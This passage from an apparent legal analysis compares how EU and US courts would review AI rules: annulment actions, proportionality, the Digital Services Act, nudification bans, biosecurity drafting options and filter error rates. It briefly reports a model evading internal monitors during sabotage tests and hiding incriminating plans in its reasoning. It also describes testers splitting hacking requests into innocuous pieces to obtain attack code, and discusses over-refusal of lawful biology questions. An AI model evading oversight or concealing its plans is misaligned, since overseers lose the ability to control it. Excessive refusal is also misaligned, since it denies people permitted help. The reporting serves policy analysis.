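A company can't sue merely because the Commission opens an investigation. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that starting proceedings is only a preparatory step. The company must wait for a decision that changes its legal position. The company then has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul that decision, and can appeal the General Court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law.

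The EU treaties allow four grounds of challenge:

- **Lack of competence.** OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that Article 2(8) put the tests outside the Commission's powers.
- **A serious procedural failure.** The Commission may have withheld evidence or given inadequate reasons. In *Qualcomm v Commission* (2022), the General Court annulled a competition fine of €997 million, partly because the Commission hadn't properly recorded meetings and calls with third parties.
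- **Breach of the treaties or another rule of law.** This covers misreading the Act, getting the facts wrong, and imposing a disproportionate measure. A company could also argue that the part of the Act behind the decision is itself invalid.
- **Misuse of powers.** A company would have to show that the Commission used a safety power for some other purpose, such as protecting European competitors. Courts rarely accept this.

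A company can also sometimes challenge a demand for information. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled one because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. That demand was a formal decision under competition law, and it is unsettled whether a company could challenge a request under the AI Act in the same way.

EU judges usually give the Commission some leeway on complex technical questions, but they have full power to cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A company that relied on its lawyers' reading of the research exemption might still be found negligent. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that mistaken legal advice doesn't excuse a company from a competition fine.

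Suing doesn't suspend the Commission's decision. To keep selling a model that the Commission has ordered off the market, the developer would have to persuade a judge that its case is serious, that it faces serious and irreparable harm before the final ruling, and that the balance of interests favours suspending the order. Purely financial losses rarely count as irreparable harm.

### Exports and the public domain

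The AI Act governs models supplied in the EU, while the 2021 dual-use regulation governs exports of sensitive items from the EU. National authorities issue the export licences, based on a common EU list. The 2025 version of the list had no specific entry for the weights of frontier models.

Even for listed items, the controls generally don't cover software or technology "in the public domain", meaning available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" other than copyright. Weights that anyone may download and pass on should therefore qualify, whether officials class them as software or as technology, but weights under a licence that forbids sharing probably would not. The exemption leaves the same gap as the American exclusion for published material.

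The exemption is in the notes to the list, so its effect on unlisted items is less certain. A national authority can require a licence for an unlisted item by informing the exporter that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An authority could use that power to stop a developer from sending closed weights to a particular buyer, but would have more trouble using it against open publication, which isn't directed at one.

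## EU rules on outputs, and how EU courts review both kinds of rule

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Minnesota defends its similar ban by arguing that it regulates a tool. The EU's legislators acknowledged in the preamble to the EU ban that it interferes with freedom of expression, and explained why they thought the interference was justified.

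### Why EU law can restrict outputs openly

All EU legislation must comply with the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. Article 11 protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and share information and ideas. It must give at least as much protection as the corresponding right in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces.

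The First Amendment lists no permitted limits on speech, so American judges had to develop their own, whereas the European texts include them. Article 10 of the Convention allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society for reasons such as national security, preventing crime and protecting other people's rights. Article 52 of the Charter sets the conditions for limiting any Charter right. A European judge can therefore apply the ordinary test to a law that restricts speech because of its content, and can uphold it. Content still matters, because European courts protect political speech much more strongly than advertising.

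Companies can also invoke Article 16 of the Charter, which protects the freedom to conduct a business. This is usually their main argument against a method rule, since a duty to secure weights, for example, costs money but does not restrict speech. Article 16 gives weaker protection than freedom of expression does. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice upheld a rule that made a broadcaster with exclusive football rights let competitors show short news extracts and charge them no more than the cost of providing access. The Court said governments may interfere with business freedom in many ways in the public interest. A method rule is therefore still easier to defend than an output rule in the EU, though the difference is smaller than in the United States.

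### The proportionality test, step by step

Suppose the EU required every chatbot to refuse requests for instructions on making a nerve agent. If a developer challenged the rule, the judges would ask:

1. Does it limit a protected right? It stops people from reading something, so Article 11 probably applies, and it costs the developer money, so Article 16 does too.
2. Is the law clear enough to follow? "Instructions for making a listed nerve agent" is. "Dangerous chemistry" may not be.
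3. Does the essence of the right survive? Users could still discuss chemistry, the history of chemical weapons and whether to ban them.
4. Does the rule serve a general interest or protect other people's rights? Preventing mass poisoning plainly does.
5. Is it suitable? It has to contribute to the aim, so the developer would point out any instructions that a search engine finds in seconds.
6. Is it necessary? The rule fails if something milder would work as well, such as letting vetted laboratories have the answers.
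7. Is the burden excessive for the benefit? Blocking a few harmless questions by mistake probably isn't. Fining a company half its turnover for one missed answer would be.

The sixth step resembles strict scrutiny, but EU judges often apply it more gently. If legislators had to make complex economic or technical choices, judges usually intervene only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate. The Court of Justice still struck down a directive under this test in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). The directive made telecoms companies keep records of almost everyone's communications, and the court found that it set too few limits on who was covered and who could see the data.

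EU law also makes it easier to act against harms that haven't happened yet. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's lower court, now called the General Court, upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists were unsure whether using it this way made human infections harder to treat. The court held that authorities could act without waiting for proof, as long as the risk wasn't purely hypothetical. That precedent would help defend a duty to test models for dangerous knowledge of pathogens, but it would help less with a restriction on speech, because the case concerned feed additives.

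### Upload filters

The EU's 2019 copyright directive made sites such as YouTube liable for infringing uploads unless they used their best efforts to keep out works that copyright owners had identified. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), Poland argued that sites could comply only by using software to check every upload before publication, and that this would violate freedom of expression.

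The Court of Justice largely accepted the first point. It saw no valid alternative at present to automatic recognition and filtering, according to IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022). It agreed that this limits freedom of expression, but dismissed Poland's case because it found that the directive contained enough safeguards. Users keep the right to upload parodies and quotations, and can complain if a site blocks them. According to SCL's *Court of Justice dismisses Polish Government’s action against Article 17*, the Court added that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. Sites also do not have to block material if they would need to make their own legal assessment to know it was unlawful.

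This ruling gives EU legislators a way to require output filters for AI, but only for material that software can identify reliably. A filter that recognises copies of known abuse images should pass, but one that blocks "misinformation" probably wouldn't, because a person would have to judge what is true. The duty's scope also matters, since in *Scarlet Extended* (2011) the Court ruled against making an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic indefinitely and at its own expense.

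### A broadcasting ban

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned RT France and several other Russian outlets from broadcasting in the EU until July 31. The ban also covered anyone who might "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to broadcast" the outlets' content (quoted in Radel-Cormann, 2022, *General Court judgment T-125/22 dismissing RT France's action for annulment*). RT France sued, and the General Court dismissed the case on July 27.

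The General Court's reasoning on the essence of the right was that the ban was temporary and reversible, and that RT France could still do research, conduct interviews and broadcast outside the EU (Law and Public Policy Center, 2022). According to Elvinger Hoss' *EU General Court confirms certain sanctions in the context of Ukrainian crisis*, the judges also stressed how strongly television can influence public opinion, and accepted that governments may restrict large-scale media support for a war of aggression. They thought that milder measures, such as an on-screen warning, would be less effective.

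An American court would almost certainly have struck this ban down as viewpoint-based, and *Lamont* protects the right to receive foreign propaganda. The European scholars Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022), in *RT France v. Council*, also criticise the RT ruling, describing it as arguably a "deeply-problematic" application of human rights law. The Council later extended the ban, which weakens the argument that it was temporary. For AI, the case might support an emergency measure against a chatbot that a hostile government runs as a propaganda outlet, but it gives much less support to a permanent rule on what chatbots may say about Russia.

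### Duties for very large platforms

The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, puts its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Amazon argued that the Commission should not have designated its shop as one of them, and challenged the designation criteria themselves (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2026). The General Court (2025) considered Amazon's claims about expression, business freedom, property, equal treatment and privacy, and dismissed the case on November 19, 2025.

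The judges accepted that the law interferes with Amazon's business. They examined its duties on transparency, data access and recommendation systems and found the interference proportionate, according to Tar's *Amazon must follow DSA’s toughest obligations, EU judges rule* (2025). Their main reason was that such large platforms can spread illegal content or undermine fundamental rights, including consumer protection, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon may remain subject to additional EU regulations, EU Court rules*. Amazon said it intended to appeal, according to AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025).

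*Amazon* is the most useful of the three cases for defending method rules. The court let legislators use size as a rough measure of risk, which should help the Commission defend the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations. But Amazon was challenging its designation, so the court did not review an order to change what users see. Such an order would raise a more serious question under Article 11.

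### Output rules in the AI Act

| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | February 2, 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Labelling duties (Article 50) | August 2, 2026, but December 2, 2026 for machine-readable marks from systems already on the market | €15 million or 3% |
| Bans on nudification and on generating child abuse material (Article 5) | December 2, 2026 | €35 million or 7% |

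The higher figure is the limit for large companies. Smaller companies generally face the lower one, with some exceptions described in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

The manipulation ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that invents a medical emergency to get a lonely user's savings would probably break the ban, but one that persuades a million people to support a tax rise with honest arguments would not. A related ban covers systems that exploit people because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

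Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The same applies to AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For obvious satire or fiction, the disclosure must not spoil the work, which avoids the problem Christopher Kohls had with California's label.

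The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the nudification ban. A provider is liable if its system's purpose is to make nudified images. A provider is also liable if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and its system would foreseeably produce such images repeatedly without major technical changes. Safeguards could include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Someone who uses a system professionally breaks the ban only by using it to make such images, so an accidental image doesn't count.

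The second situation combines an output rule with a method rule. The provider has to prevent certain images, but its liability depends on how well it tried to prevent them. The regulation also allows testers to try to produce abuse material when checking whether a system complies, which removes a serious obstacle to testing.

The bans on child abuse material go further than American law easily can, because they cover wholly synthetic images, which the First Amendment protects unless they are obscene. The EU's rules may be harder to enforce than to draft. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites remained accessible in the EU after the ban began.

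### How the Digital Services Act combines two kinds of duty

The Digital Services Act's first set of duties concerns illegal content. A platform must let users report it, and can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal material and doesn't act promptly. EU and national laws define what is illegal, so a post may be unlawful in one member state and lawful in another. The Act bars governments from making platforms monitor everything their users post.

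The second set applies only to very large platforms and search engines. They must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children and users' mental well-being. Much of the speech that contributes to those harms is lawful.

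On December 3, 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act by doing too little about scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests checking advertisers' identities and sharing warnings with banks. In November, the Commission had preliminarily found TikTok in breach over its recommendation feed. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that the concern was that users who watch videos about sadness or weight loss get more and more of them. Each video may be lawful, but the alleged harm comes from repetition. TikTok disputes the findings. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

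The Digital Services Act was written for services that host or search other people's material, so a chatbot with its own app doesn't fit its categories well. The Act applies more easily to a chatbot built into a very large platform, which is why its first major test for generative AI concerns Grok, which is built into X.

### The Grok investigation

The Commission opened its investigation on January 26, 2026, after people used Grok to undress women and children in photographs on X. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two main questions: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before launching features that would greatly change those risks. The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised",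 but opening an investigation does not establish a breach.

The investigation was still open on December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) described it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* as a test of whether the Act works. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". In her view, Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, companies will find it harder to leave an AI feature out of a risk report by treating it as a separate product.

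X received a €120 million fine in a separate case in late 2025, partly for misleading users with its blue checkmarks. X has asked the General Court to annul that fine, and the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

Vergnolle also asks whether Europe needs a new nudification ban when it could enforce the Digital Services Act more strictly. The ban fills a gap, because a small website built only for nudification has no duty to assess systemic risks. But a large platform such as X already had that duty, so the ban can't make up for weak enforcement of the Act against such platforms.

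### Minnesota's ban under the EU test

Minnesota's law would pass the early steps of the EU test because it defines a narrow kind of image clearly enough, doesn't restrict other speech, and protects people's dignity and privacy. European law gives that aim extra weight, because a government can violate the Convention by failing to protect people from each other. In *Söderman v Sweden* (2013), the Strasbourg court ruled against Sweden because its law had given no remedy to a girl whose stepfather tried to film her naked. The US Constitution generally creates no duty to provide such protection. A European judge would therefore weigh the developer's rights against the victim's, without first deciding whether the law regulates a tool or a picture.

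Minnesota's ban would have trouble passing the necessity test. It applies even if the person in the picture agreed, although a law can protect victims while respecting consent, as the EU's own ban does. Minnesota's ban also covers some pictures that reveal little, such as one of a woman in a bikini, while the EU's excludes partly nude images that don't expose intimate parts.

The lack of a fault requirement would be less of a problem in itself. In *Urbán* (2012), a case about lorry drivers' record sheets, the Court of Justice accepted strict liability but rejected a flat fine that applied regardless of how serious the offence was. Minnesota's fines are maximums, so a judge could adjust them, but a fine of $500,000 per image with no overall cap would be hard to justify against a company with good safeguards.

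A European court would therefore probably accept a ban on nudification but object to Minnesota's treatment of consent and perhaps its penalties. An American court could object to the same features, but it may first apply strict scrutiny and require much stronger proof. The European court would start from a conflict between two rights and give legislators more room to resolve it.

Satire may have less protection in the EU than in Minnesota. Minnesota says its law doesn't cover a parody nobody would believe. The EU regulation treats an image as realistic if the person's face or body looks real, however absurd the scene. xAI's example of two politicians as sumo wrestlers could therefore fall under the EU ban if it showed their bare buttocks. A developer could cite *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v Austria* (2007), in which the Strasbourg court voted four to three to protect a satirical painting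 of naked public figures. But those figures had painted bodies and newspaper photographs for heads, so nobody could have mistaken the scene for real. The EU should have included an exemption for satire.

### Whether vague risk duties suppress lawful speech

Critics of the Digital Services Act argue that a government can suppress lawful speech without banning it. Nobody knows exactly what counts as a "negative effect on civic discourse". A platform risks a large fine if it removes too little, but usually only annoys some users if it removes too much, so a cautious company will delete more. The Commission is also a political body. In August 2024, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of enforcing the Act, wrote to Elon Musk about harmful content just before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. The Commission said afterwards that it hadn't approved the letter's timing or wording, but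 a platform could reasonably have taken it as a threat.

Defenders reply that the Act also protects speech. Harm to freedom of expression is one of the risks that platforms must assess, so a policy of deleting lawful posts could break the law. Users have a right to reasons when a platform removes their posts, and can appeal. Measures must also be proportionate, so a company can challenge an excessive demand in court. The findings against Meta and TikTok give this reply some support, because they focus on advertiser checks and the design of a feed. X's failure to mention Grok in its risk reports suggests that vague duties can also let a company overlook an obvious danger.

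The defence is weaker for AI models. People whose posts are removed know about it and can complain, but the Act gives users no comparable right when a chatbot refuses a lawful question. Such refusals are a real drawback, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 showed. If legislators extend risk duties to model outputs, they should make developers measure how often their safeguards block lawful requests, publish the results alongside the safety tests, and give users a way to report mistakes.

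## Drafting one safety aim four ways and comparing which aims survive

A legislature that wants to keep AI models from helping people make biological weapons could ban dangerous answers, make developers publish a risk assessment, make them test the model and maintain safeguards, or require a licence for transferring model weights. Courts would treat these four clauses very differently, and the clauses most likely to be upheld are not the ones that address the harm most directly.

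Lawmakers have better evidence for this aim than they had when California debated SB 1047. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model. As a precaution, the company assumes that this model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known weapon. The model scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, while experts averaged 0.22. But both sides in a lawsuit could cite the card, because it also reports that reviewers caught the model guessing at doses and that Anthropic concluded it can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

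### Banning the answers

"A provider must not let its model give the public instructions or troubleshooting that would substantially help an untrained person make or release a listed pathogen or toxin. A provider does not break this section if it maintained tested safeguards and promptly fixed the failure. This section does not cover information that anyone can easily find, or answers to laboratories that the agency has vetted."

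In the United States this clause is content-based, so its drafter can expect strict scrutiny. The main precedent for defending it would be *Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert help to terrorist groups. Whether the clause survives would depend on the evidence.

The government would have to show that a model adds to what an attacker can already do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". A judge would probably give a company's statement about its own product more weight than a legislator's fears.

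The government would also have to show that nothing less restrictive would work as well. A challenger would suggest requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which regulates a sale rather than an AI's answer. Test results on this alternative are mixed. Anthropic reports that when testers had Mythos 5.1 design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses and get past such screening, the model met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test by SecureBio, a nonprofit. A version of Astra without the usual refusals gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks, though SecureBio's experts weren't sure the design would work in practice. A state could argue that screening alone won't be enough for long, but its argument would rest on a trend.

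An EU court would probably find the clause proportionate, because it names the pathogens, exempts vetted laboratories and excuses a provider that took reasonable care.

The ban is weak in practice because it applies to answers one at a time. OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. An attacker can also divide a plan into questions that each look harmless. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs did this with hacking tasks, sending Fable 5.1 defensive and educational requests that Anthropic allows. In four sessions they got working attack code, though only with help from a weaker model.

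### Publishing a risk assessment

"Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish an assessment of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The assessment must list the tests, their dates and results, and the safeguards in use. The developer may withhold details that would help an attacker, but must give them to the agency in confidence."

American courts would look at whether each item is a fact or an opinion. The Ninth Circuit has blocked rules that made companies give opinions on harmful content, while a trial judge has let California's duty to summarise training data stand for now. The 0.58 score on the virology test is a fact, whereas Anthropic's conclusion that its safeguards make the risk "low, but still not negligible" is an opinion. The clause's list of tests would therefore probably survive, but the overall assessment might not.

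A drafter could make more of the assessment factual by requiring developers to set their thresholds in advance. Anthropic had decided that a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks would be notable, and anyone can check that the model's scores of 0.81 and 0.87 were above that. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the newer Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but complains that nobody can tell what score would have crossed it.

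The clause would face few obstacles in the EU, where developers already send a similar report to the AI Office under the Code of Practice. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for that code and California's SB 53, so one more report should add only modest cost.

### Testing and maintaining safeguards

"Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must test whether the model could substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon. If it could, the developer must choose safeguards that reduce the risk, test them against people trying to bypass them, keep them working after release, and measure how many lawful questions they block."

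The testing duty would probably survive in the United States, but the safeguard duty is harder to defend. A developer would argue that the duty depends on what the model can explain, and that complying means stopping the model from explaining it. The state would answer that the developer can choose how to comply, for example by checking who its customers are or closing suspicious accounts.

The result would probably depend on how far officials can overrule the developer's choice. If the agency can order a model to refuse particular questions, the clause is effectively an output ban. If it can only check that the developer's own safeguards work, a court is more likely to apply intermediate scrutiny. The EU imposes almost the same duty under Article 55 of the AI Act, and a challenge there would mostly concern cost.

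A statute has to define "substantially help", because different measures can lead to different conclusions. It could count the time saved or the chance of success. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

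### Licensing transfers of weights

"No one may transfer the unpublished weights of a frontier model to another organisation, or out of the country, without a licence. The agency must decide within 30 days, grant the licence if the recipient meets the published security standard, and give reasons for any refusal. This section does not apply to publishing weights for anyone to download."

This clause has the best chance in an American court. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, although Paradis disagrees and no court has decided. A private transfer between companies also resembles publishing much less than a public download does. The words "must grant" matter because Mark and Scher advise regulators to state what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins, so that a court can tell whether the agency has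 wrongly denied it.

In the EU the clause would limit the freedom to conduct a business, which gets weaker protection than speech. It would be safest if it covered only exports from the EU, since requiring a licence to send weights from France to Spain would obstruct the single market.

A licence helps by keeping copies of the model away from people who would remove its safeguards, but it does not affect someone who asks for help through an ordinary chat window.

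### What tailoring means in numbers

How well an AI filter is tailored depends partly on how many malicious questions it catches and how many legitimate ones it blocks. Suppose people ask a model 10 million biology questions a day, and 100 of them are malicious. Suppose also that a filter catches 95% of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest.

| | Asked | Blocked | Answered |
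|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Lawful | 9,999,900 | about 50,000 | about 9,950,000 |

The state would say that the filter stops nearly every attack and lets through 99.5% of lawful questions, while the company would say that it blocks about 526 lawful questions for each malicious one it stops. Both are right, because malicious questions are so rare that even a 0.5% error rate on lawful questions produces far more wrongful refusals than correct ones.

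Now suppose a slower, more careful check reviews every blocked question. It clears 90% of the lawful ones but lets through 5% of the malicious ones. The system then stops about 90 malicious questions instead of 95, and refuses about 5,000 lawful ones instead of 50,000.

A company could argue that the second check shows the law is badly tailored, but the state could respond under either American test. Under strict scrutiny, an alternative counts only if it works as well, and this one misses five more attacks. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state doesn't have to choose the least restrictive method, though 45,000 avoidable refusals might well be "substantially more" than necessary. The last step of the EU test is to weigh the 45,000 refusals directly against the five attacks, and the result would depend on how much harm answering those five could do.

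If the filter had a 95% chance of catching each question independently, an attacker who needed ten separate answers would have about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of getting them all. Real attempts aren't independent, because a trick that works once usually works again. That is a good reason to require developers to repair failures quickly, instead of fining them for each answer that gets through.

### What real filters do

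The 95% in the example is close to an older result. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that filters cut the success rate of advanced jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the earlier system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and that its successor refuses 0.05%.

Those refusal rates are lower than the example's 0.5%, but they cover questions on every subject, so the rate for biology questions alone could be higher. If 1% of all questions concerned biology and all the wrongful refusals were of those questions, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of biology questions were wrongly refused, or 500,000 a day in the example.

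Anthropic's Fable 5 went much further at launch, blocking almost all biology questions. An update in August 2026 cut the number of blocked questions by about 85%. If all 10 million questions in the example had triggered the original filter, about 1.5 million still would. Fable 5 continues to block questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design because lawful and harmful work in these fields can look alike. For instance, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom.

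When Fable 5 blocks a question, the system passes it to a less capable model rather than refusing completely. A law that allows this burdens speech less than one that requires a complete refusal. Developers can also base access on who the user is. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that biomedical organisations can apply for the version with looser safeguards. That helps an established laboratory, but not a student or a journalist who wants to stay anonymous.

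OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes blocking the response immediately, followed by an automated review and, when needed, a human one. Because the review comes after the refusal, it protects lawful users less than a check beforehand would. It does give staff a chance to learn of a violent plan, which matters for any law that depends on what the company knew.

Legislators could easily misread some figures in the latest system cards. Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless questions on sensitive topics in the claude.ai app, and none through the developer interface without added instructions. Anthropic ran that test across 16 policy areas with its production filters switched off, so the results show how often the model itself refuses, not how often the biology filter blocks questions. A statute should require developers to report the share of lawful biology questions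 blocked with every safeguard running, and how many of those went to a weaker model.

### Eight safety aims under US law

The table applies the same reasoning to other aims. "Settled" means appellate courts have upheld the same kind of rule in final decisions. "Preliminary" means courts have issued only temporary orders, or rulings that a higher court may still change. "Inferred" means no court has ruled on such a rule, so the table's verdict relies on cases on other subjects.

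| Aim | Strongest lawful form | Main legal weakness | Harm left uncovered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help | Test the model and maintain safeguards that the developer chooses | The duty depends on what the model can explain | Open-weight copies; plans split into harmless questions | Inferred |
| Cyberattack ability | Require safeguards if a model breaks into test networks | Explaining a flaw to a person is speech | Attacks by people who learned from the model | Inferred |
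| Loss of control | Require containment, monitoring and a shutdown ability | Vague standards | Models that evade their monitors | Inferred |
| Theft of weights | Encrypt weights, limit access and report breaches | Careless wording may also ban publication | Weights that developers publish | Inferred, with little doubt |
| Sexual imagery of real people | Ban realistic images made without consent, with a fault requirement | Strict scrutiny | Images made privately with open-weight models | Preliminary |
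| Mass persuasion | Make chatbots say that they are machines | A state can't restrict speech for being too persuasive | Honest persuasion on a huge scale | Inferred |
| Discrimination | Apply existing law to the employer's or lender's decision | Rules on what a chatbot says about race are content-based | Biased answers that lead to no decision | Settled |
| Election deception | Ban knowingly false statements about when, where and how to vote | Wider deepfake bans catch satire | A fake video of a candidate on the eve of a vote | Inferred |

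The verdict on discrimination is settled only because courts have long treated hiring and lending decisions as conduct. Minnesota's ban is on hold during an appeal, so the verdict on sexual imagery is preliminary.

A rule that courts uphold may still fail for reasons that rewording the statute would not fix. For example, a state could lawfully require developers to monitor their models, but OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to carry out sabotage. Astra is also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning.

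Persuasion has the opposite problem: the harm may be real, but the law can barely restrict it. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and the model scored in the range the company associates with harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Even with stronger evidence, a ban might not survive in a US court, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Sorrell* against a state that considered drug marketing too persuasive.

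EU law goes further on two of these aims by banning harmful manipulation and nudification. No court has reviewed either ban, so the conclusion that they would survive is also an inference.

### What legally safe rules cost

If drafters always choose the form most likely to survive, they will protect model weights well but leave people exposed to harms caused by what a model says or shows. Requiring developers to encrypt weights or file test results on time does little to help someone whom a chatbot talks out of their savings, or a woman who appears in a fake nude picture.

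Indirect rules can also suppress more speech than direct ones. Suppose a statute fines developers for every malicious question that gets through but ignores wrongful refusals. A developer that could catch 99 attacks instead of 95 by refusing 5% of lawful questions would have a strong incentive to do so. It would turn away another 450,000 lawful questions a day to stop four more attacks. A court would probably not let a legislature order a block as wide as the one Anthropic chose for Fable 5's launch. But the First Amendment restricts only governments, so a biologist who loses access to answers can't sue the developer for censorship. To challenge the statute, the biologist would have to show that it caused the refusal, and the company might have been just as cautious without it.

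Critics of current doctrine think judges should stop pushing lawmakers in this direction. Aviel and colleagues trace part of the problem to cases about religious speakers. In *303 Creative*, the Supreme Court sided with a Christian designer of wedding websites without asking whether Colorado had a compelling reason for its law. Technology companies almost immediately cited *303 Creative* in *Moody*, but the Court left open whether they should get the same protection. Aviel and colleagues say the Court must now either give them that protection or favour religious speakers, which would break its own rule of neutrality.

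Their argument also weakens the case for indirect rules. They say companies can now attack rules on transparency, expert oversight, risk management and design as restraints on speech. A legislature that chooses a vaguer duty to manage risk over a direct ban on weapon instructions may therefore get a less effective law and still have to defend it under the First Amendment.

The best reply is that strict review protects people from officials who call unwelcome ideas dangerous. If a government only had to show that a ban was reasonable, it could ban criticism of a vaccine or a guide to organising strikes. This objection is strong against bans on persuasion and election falsehoods, because officials have an obvious interest in who wins those arguments, but much weaker against bans on pathogen recipes, which take no side in any debate. Justices Kagan and Sotomayor made a similar point in *Chiles*,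 but a drafter can't count on getting the three more votes needed for a majority.

A weapons bill could combine all four forms, with separate sections for the safeguard duty, the list of published tests and the weights licence, plus a narrow output ban with a severability clause. If legislators leave out the ban because a court might strike it down, no court will decide whether a narrow, well-supported ban is constitutional.
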